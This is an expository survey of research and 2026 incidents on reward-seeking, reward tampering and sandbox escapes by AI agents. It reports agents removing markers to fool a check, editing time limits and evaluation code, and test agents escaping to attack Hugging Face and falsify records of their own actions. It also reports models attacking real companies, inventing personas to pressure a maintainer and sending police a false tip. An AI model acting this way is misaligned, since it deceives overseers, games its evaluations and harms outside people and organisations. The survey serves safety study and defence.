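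Denison's model had no training in editing reward functions, so it was doing more than repeating a learned action when it edited its own. But its instructions gave the location of the reward code, and it left the code alone in more than 99.8% of trials. A model with a strong, general desire for reward would probably have tampered more often, unless it usually failed to notice the opportunity.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

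Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other learns the reverse. Then

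gap = share of single quotes from the first copy − share from the second copy

Suppose the first copy uses single quotes 90% of the time and the second 20%, a gap of 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model simply had a habit of using single quotes, both copies might use them 80% of the time, and the gap would be zero.

The documents describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's because a model might otherwise assume that everyone wants the same thing. If the documents mentioned only the grader's preference for single quotes, a model might use them on the assumption that users preferred them too. The researchers also left the grader's preference out of the prompt, because stating it there might let a capable model recognise the test.

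To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader, but the result makes a small gap hard to interpret.

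They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

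| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A fixed habit of breaking promises would not explain the late version's gap. The 87% was close to that version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the change came from its belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

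With coding styles, the gap in the grader's favour also grew on average during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two. The researchers suggest that the models may have recalled the documents less often in those two sets.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. In GPT-OSS-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style was 33 points before that training and 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Learning to hack can make a model much more responsive to its grader, but the size of the effect varies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, stresses that reward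 hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model might always skip difficult tests without considering its reward, while a reward-seeking model might behave well because it expects good behaviour to score highly.

### Hints, scratchpads and honest offers

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment with no files or tests to edit. The user asks for an odd or an even number, and a hint in the prompt says that the opposite answer will be rewarded. Versions of o3 from late in its capabilities training followed the hint more often than earlier ones. They also became more likely to follow it when the reward was called a "score" or "grade", but did not follow it when the label suggested a cost or a loss. A habit of editing tests does not easily explain this result, though following a hint about a number is still very different from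 tampering with real training code.

A model's written reasoning isn't enough on its own to answer the question. OpenAI found that, in the test with the regulatory report, 54.9% of responses from the late version of o3 contained reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario. By release, after safety training, that share had fallen to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions had fallen from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

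A model that clearly pursues reward may want it for its own sake, or may want to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish between these motives. The second is more worrying, because a model with that motive has no reason to keep satisfying graders once they can no longer affect it.

Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" in which developers give a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated system. A model that wants only its current reward should set the reward to maximum, even if this leads the developers not to release it, while a model protecting a longer-term goal has a reason to hold back. But the test works only if the model believes the offer, and training against bad results might teach it to distrust later offers. The late version of o3 already distrusted some of what it was told. When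 its prompt said that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff and followed the hint.

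## Self-improving agents that changed their own tests

The models in Denison and colleagues' study edited a mock reward function that controlled no real training. A self-improving agent's job is to edit working code, and that code can affect the test used to judge its edits.

In most of these systems, the agent changes the harness around the language model, including its prompts, tools and logging code, while the model stays the same. The agent proposes a change, and the system runs the changed version on some tasks, scores it, and keeps or discards it. The next change starts from one of the kept versions.

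### The loop in the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known self-improving system. It evaluates each change with coding tests, instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, a selection program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

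| Step | What controls it | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a parent | Selection program | No |
| Propose and write a change | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Yes |
| Run the new version | The agent's code, inside a sandbox with a time limit | Its own code only |
| Score the new version | Tests and scoring functions | Not directly, but it can change logs that a scoring function reads |
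| Keep or discard it | Archive program | No |

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. Most of this improvement was probably genuine. When the researchers replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the run, the first agent solved 19% and the best agent solved 59.5%.

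The researchers kept the selection and archive programs fixed to save computation, and suggested that a future version could let the agent edit them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a later system, HyperAgents, made the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

### A longer time limit

An earlier system edited its experiments rather than itself. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a program from the company Sakana AI that thinks of research ideas, writes and runs code to test them, and writes up the results as papers. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the program sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. This was an attempt to change a rule, because the goal "finish within the time limit" would then refer to a longer limit.

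Sakana AI announced that its system sometimes modified and launched "its own execution script". Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a less dramatic explanation from Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the case. The coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. Here the experiment had run out of time, and removing the time limit fixes that error. Nobody had tried to stop the system from editing the limit.

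Koppel's account can explain the edit without assuming that the system had a goal of getting more computing time. But the researchers had set the limit to control how long experiments ran, and removing it causes them the same problem whether the system does so to clear an error or to get more time.

The system's willingness to edit the set-up was sometimes useful. The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one type of experiment, and in every run that produced a paper, the system noticed the error and fixed it. Creating the folder and extending the limit both removed an obstacle, but the researchers wanted to keep the limit, which the system could not have learned from an error message.

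Other edits in these experiments were mistakes. In one run, the system added a command that relaunched it, and the processes multiplied until someone stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of its results at every training update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. The researchers recommended a strict sandbox with limits on storage and internet access. Such controls matter more as people come to rely on the system's output. Lu, Lu and colleagues report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that a manuscript written by the system passed a first round of peer review.

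### The missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine case began with an attempt to reduce how often the agent made up tool results. When the context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the invented log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

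Zhang and colleagues gave the system a new score for reducing these false claims. When the agent actually used a tool, its code added markers to the record. The model was never supposed to write these markers itself, so any marker in its text meant it was imitating a tool record. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations. An agent with no imitations could earn up to one more point for using tools in all its calls to the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

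The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the checking functions from it, because agents that could see these functions cheated more often.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but one of them removed the markers. The model then had no markers to copy into its invented tool results, so the checking function found nothing, although the underlying problem remained.

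This was reward tampering, because the agent altered the information the scoring function received. It is less clear whether the agent meant to fool the check. Its new code still recorded each tool's name, input and result, but in a different format, which a comment described as a switch from text markers to a structured format. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but a reviewer who didn't know about the check might have thought it was code cleanup. The agent could not see the checking functions, so it may not have known how the edit would affect its score.

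The loop can reward such an edit even if the agent didn't foresee its effect. Removing the markers produced the highest possible score, and a high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent. Simulated creatures evolved to exploit faulty physics in the same way.

Sakana AI says the team caught the edit quickly because the archive records every change and the version it came from.

### An audit of five systems

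Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful behaviour in their main experiments, and said that the agents' changes focused mainly on improving their coding. Wang, Zhang and Shao later checked the published records of the main runs in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), and flagged 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. The findings probably differ in part because the audit defined a problem much more broadly.

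The audit defines harness tampering as a change that makes an agent appear better without making it more capable, or that breaks a condition the harness should satisfy. In one example, two lines in an otherwise harmless change overwrote the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

Each finding gets two labels. One gives the part of the loop where the problem occurs:

- execution, which runs a version
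- evaluation, which turns its output into a score
- selection, which keeps or rejects it
- recording, which stores the result
- propagation, which passes code, records or memory to a later iteration.

The other label gives the condition that the change breaks.

| Condition | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened |
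| Procedural integrity | The change follows the required procedure |
| Authorisation and access | The agent uses only what it has permission to use |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files and data stay intact |
| Provenance | Each result carries the correct source and version |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing |

The overwritten accuracy is a recording problem that breaks representational fidelity. Neither label depends on the agent's intent or on whether the change helped its score, so an edit that accidentally drops a required log entry can also count.

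Nobody had labelled the real changes, so Wang and colleagues built a test set by having GPT-5.6 Sol write pairs of edits to insert into recorded changes from three of the systems. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to do the same job, but only one broke a condition. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor could not find the tampering by recognising that model's style alone. The evaluation set had 1,765 examples for deciding whether a given edit was tampering and 1,801 for finding tampered lines within a whole change. People checked a subset of the data.

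The table shows how well four of the models found the tampered lines. Recall is the share of planted tampering that a model found, and the false-positive rate is the share of planted harmless edits that it flagged as tampering.

| Auditor | Recall | False-positive rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
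| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |

The researchers chose Luna for the real records because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. They ran it once on each iteration of five systems. HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve agents that can change their own code. ADAS searches for new agent designs, and AFlow searches for better workflows. The agents in ScientistOne, an automated research system, edit their workspaces and shared settings, but the system does not evolve its own harness.

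| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

### How far to trust the flags

These percentages are one model's judgements, and the error rates from the planted examples don't convert them into true rates. If a fraction p of iterations each contained one tampered edit, and Luna made errors on whole iterations at the rates it showed on planted edits, it would flag

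0.749p + 0.063(1 − p)

of them. This could never exceed 74.9%, even if every iteration contained tampering, but Luna flagged 84.6% of ADAS's iterations. Some iterations may have contained several problems, which would give Luna more than one chance to find something. Luna may also have raised more false alarms on real code, or found real tampering easier to spot than the planted kind. The planted examples did not use any changes from ADAS or ScientistOne, so its accuracy on those two systems is especially uncertain.

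False alarms also add up within a large change. If Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits independently, an iteration with 15 such edits would get at least one false flag about 62% of the time, close to the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the planted ones, which the researchers designed to look like their tampered partners. The researchers inspected only a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand.

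The comparison between systems is also limited because an iteration is a different unit of work in each one. A system that rewrites much of its code at every step gives the auditor more to flag than one that slightly adjusts a workflow.

Luna was better at finding tampering than at describing it. It named the correct part of the loop for only a little over half of the planted edits it found. This weakens the finding that each system has its own pattern of tampering, such as HyperAgents mostly changing its evaluation code.

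The audit is good evidence that changes worth investigating are common in several of these systems. It doesn't establish that 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations contained cheating, or that any agent intended to deceive. A stronger test would have people label a random sample of real iterations, including some that Luna had not flagged.

### How later versions inherit a changed rule

An edit to a self-improving agent can affect every version built from it. For example, one agent might solve 30% of its tasks but contain an edit that adds 10 points to its recorded score, while another solves 35% and records its score correctly. The recorded scores would be 40 and 35, so a loop that builds on the highest-scoring agent would choose the worse one.

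All the descendants of that agent inherit the extra 10 points. Comparisons among them are fair again because they all get the same extra points, and the later scores don't look unusual. If a descendant removed the edit, its recorded score would fall by 10 points and the loop would probably discard it. The error therefore tends to persist once it has spread, and someone looking only at recent changes wouldn't find it.

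To look for inherited changes in the real systems, the audit traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run and counted the findings that were still active. The final best agents averaged 5.2 active findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In the first two systems, some findings from the first ten iterations remained until the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. ADAS's published records lacked the information needed to trace its agents' ancestors.

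These totals don't show that the changes helped the agents win. A harmless or slightly damaging edit can survive because it is in the same code as a useful one. At the average rates, five or six successive changes would produce 5.2 findings in HyperAgents, and three would produce 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. AFlow's runs were much shorter, so findings had less time to accumulate. The count would also carry forward Luna's false alarms.

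Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that testing an agent's current behaviour reveals little about the versions that will inherit its next edits. For example, an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections might gradually edit itself to put less weight on the corrections. It would keep getting better at its task and still pass familiar tests, but each correction would change it less than the one before. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to check that an agent can still learn from correction before accepting an edit. Their evidence is theoretical, apart from a small study with synthetic data.

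### A designer that leaves the verdict alone

An agent can also rewrite much of an environment without controlling how it is scored. In *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent called EnvRigger redesigns the training environments of another agent. EnvRigger watches the second agent work, looks for weaknesses, and writes code that sits between that agent and the original environment. It then tests the new environment on fresh runs and rejects or revises it if the task has become impossible or too easy.

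One of their examples is the task "put a clean mug on the desk" in a simulated house. EnvRigger has three kinds of change available:

- A Stage changes the starting situation, for example by hiding the mug in a drawer.
- A Contract changes what the agent can do or see, or how the environment responds. It might shorten the description of the room, or block the cleaning action until the agent is holding the mug.
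- A Chain adds another task, such as heating a potato and putting it on the countertop.

The code that checks for a clean mug on the desk never changes. With a Chain, the agent succeeds only if the original checks for both tasks pass. The designer writes the logic that joins the tasks, which gives it some influence, but it does not rewrite either check.

Even if the check stays the same, a success can show different things about the agent. For example, a Stage can make the task easier by cleaning the mug in advance. The check then correctly reports a clean mug on the desk, but the agent may not have cleaned anything. This is deliberate and useful in training, where an easier task can help a struggling agent learn, but it would be misleading in a test of whether the agent can clean a mug.

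For that reason, the better evidence comes from tasks that the agents had not trained on. On these tasks, agents trained in the redesigned environments scored up to 9.0 percentage points higher than agents trained in the originals, and took 9.8% fewer steps. Unlike a self-improving agent, EnvRigger is meant to make environments that are challenging but solvable, so it would gain little by making every attempt succeed.

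### Guarantees that assume a fixed reward

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask when a system can safely adopt a change that an agent has made to its own harness. A change made to fix failed tasks might break tasks that the agent already handles well. They therefore measure two effects and prove that

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Here Z is the agent's current failure rate, and L is how much improvement on failed tasks raises the overall average reward. The last term allows for losses on tasks that the agent previously completed, and δ is the largest average change, up or down, permitted on those tasks.

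For example, if an agent fails 40% of its tasks and a change raises the average reward on those tasks by 0.25, then L is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. If δ is also 0.1, losses are at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the overall gain is at least 0.04.

In practice the system has to estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues' Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if the estimated L is high enough, the estimated change on other tasks is small enough, and a positive gain remains after allowing for error. In the example, if L has to be at least 0.1 and each of the three estimates could be wrong by 0.01, the guaranteed gain falls to

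0.1 − 0.01 − (0.6 + 0.01)(0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.023

The guaranteed gains from successive changes add up, and the probability that any guarantee fails has a limit. The system must collect new reference data after each adopted change, because the agent it compares against is now different.

Once the agent is good enough, the rule rejects every change. If an agent fails only 5% of its tasks and scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, fixing every failure would raise its average score by 0.05. With δ still at 0.1, the rule sets aside 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for possible losses, which is more than any change could gain. A second rule avoids this limit by using the candidate's measured losses instead of the full allowance, but confirming small gains takes many test runs. In the worst case, with the failure rate held fixed, the minimum expected number of runs is inversely proportional to the remaining gap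 to a perfect score, so halving the gap doubles the minimum.

In an experiment on data-science coding problems, the system adopted only 2 of 288 proposed changes. Further testing suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposed changes met the target for improvement, depending on how the agent generated them. The researchers then ran fresh tests on three promising changes and confirmed that one improved performance on the tasks they used. The system had not adopted that change because the validation tests did not provide enough evidence of the gain.

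All of these guarantees assume that the reward is a fixed function of the task and the agent's output. An agent may change its prompts, code, tools and workflow, but not how a given output is scored. If the validation scores had come from the same logs, the marker-removing agent would have looked ideal under the Two-Gate rule, because it appeared to fix the failures and lose nothing elsewhere. The theorem would still be correct, but the scores used in it would no longer measure the intended reward.

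Cai and colleagues consider a reward that differs from what the designer values by at most ε for any task and output. The average score of each version can then be wrong by at most ε, so the gain from one version to the next can be wrong by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the guaranteed gain of 0.023 in the example shrinks to 0.003. If an agent can make a complete failure look like a perfect success, ε is 1, the whole range of the reward, and nothing is guaranteed.

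## Models under test that left their sandbox

Most of the agents described so far exploited or changed something inside the system their designers had given them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program with a particular flaw, which it must use to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. To measure their full ability, it also turned off the safeguards that its released products have.

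### The break-in

OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July, when agents in the test began to reach the public internet. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.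 Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it when the attack began to spread quickly took part.

The agents combined software flaws, some previously unknown, with login details that people had left exposed online. They also tried to get past automated security checks and falsify records of their own actions.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also took over a customer's application on another cloud service, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers'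 data was not affected.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In its technical report, OpenAI presents the attack mainly as a search for answers, in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Hugging Face was a sensible place to look because it hosts datasets related to such tests.

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without attacking the program. An agent whose only goal was the right flag could have stopped there, more than a day before anyone broke into Hugging Face.

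The agents kept going because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check both whether an agent's flag was right and whether it had used the intended flaw. They expected the cheat to fail the second check, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to make a cheat look legitimate. Some hoped to alter the scorer. Others hoped to replace their target program with an easier version, which would have been a rule change because "exploit this program" would then have referred to a different program.

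Wijk and colleagues had the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. Finding solutions or records of other attempts was a motive for 89 and the main one for about 30. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, the researchers had little time to check its tags, and the two motives are hard to separate, since a record of another attempt might also reveal how the scorer works. But a search for answers alone doesn't explain why agents that could already produce the flag kept going.

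The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had. By then, "solve the task" had three possible meanings.

| Whose version | What it required | Could the agents do it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intention | Get the flag by using the named flaw | Not on many tasks |
| The scorer OpenAI ran | Submit the right flag | Yes, within hours |
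| The scorer the agents imagined | Submit the right flag and appear to have used the named flaw | They were still trying days later |

The agents pursued what they believed the grader rewarded, which was neither the intended reward nor the implemented one. Højmark and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in experiments with invented documents.

Critics would have a much weaker case for saying that these agents took their goal too literally than for saying that the model in the chess experiment took "win" literally. The agents had instructions to use only the named flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Their understanding of the scorer was also close to what OpenAI wanted, since it included this requirement, but they treated the requirement as a check to get past. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, and then reasoned: "However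 task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The goal of a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help other agents. Several of these agents expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and OpenAI found some that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes their habit of using unofficial channels grew out of that training.

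A few agents refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when a third objected that this would be social engineering. Such doubts rarely changed the attack much. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

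### Unsolved tasks and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI names several causes, including that some tasks may have been impossible. No model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

ExploitGym's creators give a higher estimate, cited by Wijk and colleagues, that between 30% and 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw. Both figures could be right if models got the flag in some of these tasks without using the named flaw. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers because it checked only the flag.

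The second cause is persistence. The agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning a model was allowed to do, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its products allow. Part of this effect may be opportunity, because an agent that works for days has more time to come across the board. But OpenAI also found that agents turned to more forbidden methods as they went on. Persistence is useful when a problem is hard but solvable, and the agents often could not tell at first whether theirs was solvable.

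The third cause is that training had rewarded similar behavior. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on its own machine, with the post's "updated" time set to noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, took full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a positive reward.

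The agent's edit satisfied the instruction, but the "updated" time no longer showed when somebody last saved the post, as it normally would. The request may have been a mistake in the task, and nothing suggests that the agent sought control of the machine for any other purpose. The agent could have reported that the interface did not allow what the instructions asked. Training rewarded the outcome instead, which taught the model to treat a missing option as a reason to seek control of the system.

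In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Agents in training had also been leaving each other notes since May, and some had reached the internet.

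This evidence fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, since the models were also becoming more capable during the same run. OpenAI writes only that the rewards may have contributed. A stronger test would be to train a comparable model without rewarding such shortcuts and see whether it still left its sandbox.

OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the sparse instructions OpenAI uses for research models. These preliminary experiments suggest that much of the behaviour depended on what the model had been told about staying within bounds.

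### Tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models reached the internet without escaping, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

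In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In a closed network, the name could have referred only to the simulated company, but with the connection open it also led to a real one. The agent had not changed any rule, but the testers had accidentally changed what the goal could refer to. Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real and did not stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

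Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machine's date was 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the environment. The third model, an internal prototype, broke into one company's application but stopped when it realized that the target was real.

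In July, Anthropic considered these incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had acted on a false belief they got from their instructions. A later experiment weakened this explanation for Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited the record of the run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic now calls the models' actions misaligned, though it stresses that the models pursued no goal other than the exercise.

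The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident at Anthropic, also in the partner's tests. OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website from a test environment that was connected by mistake. Irregular investigated that incident.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose July study had counted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it says that none of them broke out of the sandbox. But in 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to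 accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were involved, compared with one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). The difference between these rates is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

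Faulty instructions also contributed here, by leading the agent in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the rules. They can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still left the sandbox. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

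In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, this time in tests and internal work that were not all about security. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a run on 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police an invented tip through a form on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had been told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but it had not been told to avoid forms in general. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

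| Case | Internet access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Blocked | Agents broke through the block |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Open by mistake | Models attacked real systems, at first taking them for simulated ones |
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | Agents used it against real people and projects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, disclosed in October | Open on purpose | The model sent a false report that no rule explicitly banned |

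Only the first case was an escape. In the other three, a stronger sandbox would have made no difference unless somebody had also closed the open connection. Those three cases are still boundary crossings, because the goal concerned a simulation or a set of practice tasks and the agent acted on the world outside it.

### Repairs and later measurements

By late August, OpenAI was separating its sandboxes more strictly, so that breaking into one service would no longer be enough to reach the internet. It had also begun to require monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the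 break-in at Hugging Face. But it had used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate may be too optimistic for new kinds of behaviour.

OpenAI is also adding training that rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the timestamp case more directly than a stronger sandbox would, because the agent can then earn reward for ending a task it cannot complete.

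AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and checks that every task can be solved in the intended way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that is triggered when a model tries to escape or is unexpectedly online. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models and found several faulty set-ups that models had made use of, but no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems. In its October disclosure, Anthropic said it had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

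The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its overall rating of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

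Even a low escape rate could matter in a large test. If each of 100 agents independently had a 3% chance of leaving its sandbox, the chance that at least one would leave would be about 95%. The agents at OpenAI also shared what they found with hundreds of others.

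## Graders and feedback channels the agent cannot write to

Nearly all the agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled from the attack on Hugging Face aimed to get information about their scorer or access to it. Designers can respond by putting part of the goal, or part of its checking, where the agent should be unable to edit it. This part, called an anchor, might be a grader on a separate machine or a proof checker with a small fixed core. Designers can also leave the feedback where the agent can edit it, but change how the agent learns from it so that tampering brings no advantage.

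### A grader outside the workspace

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, compared agents that could edit their own grader with agents that could not. Each agent had to improve a machine-learning model in a workspace, a folder containing the training code, the data and a script that scored the model on test examples. The agent proposed edits to these files, and the system applied them, trained the model and ran the script. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, recognising objects in small photographs, and classifying sentences as positive or negative.

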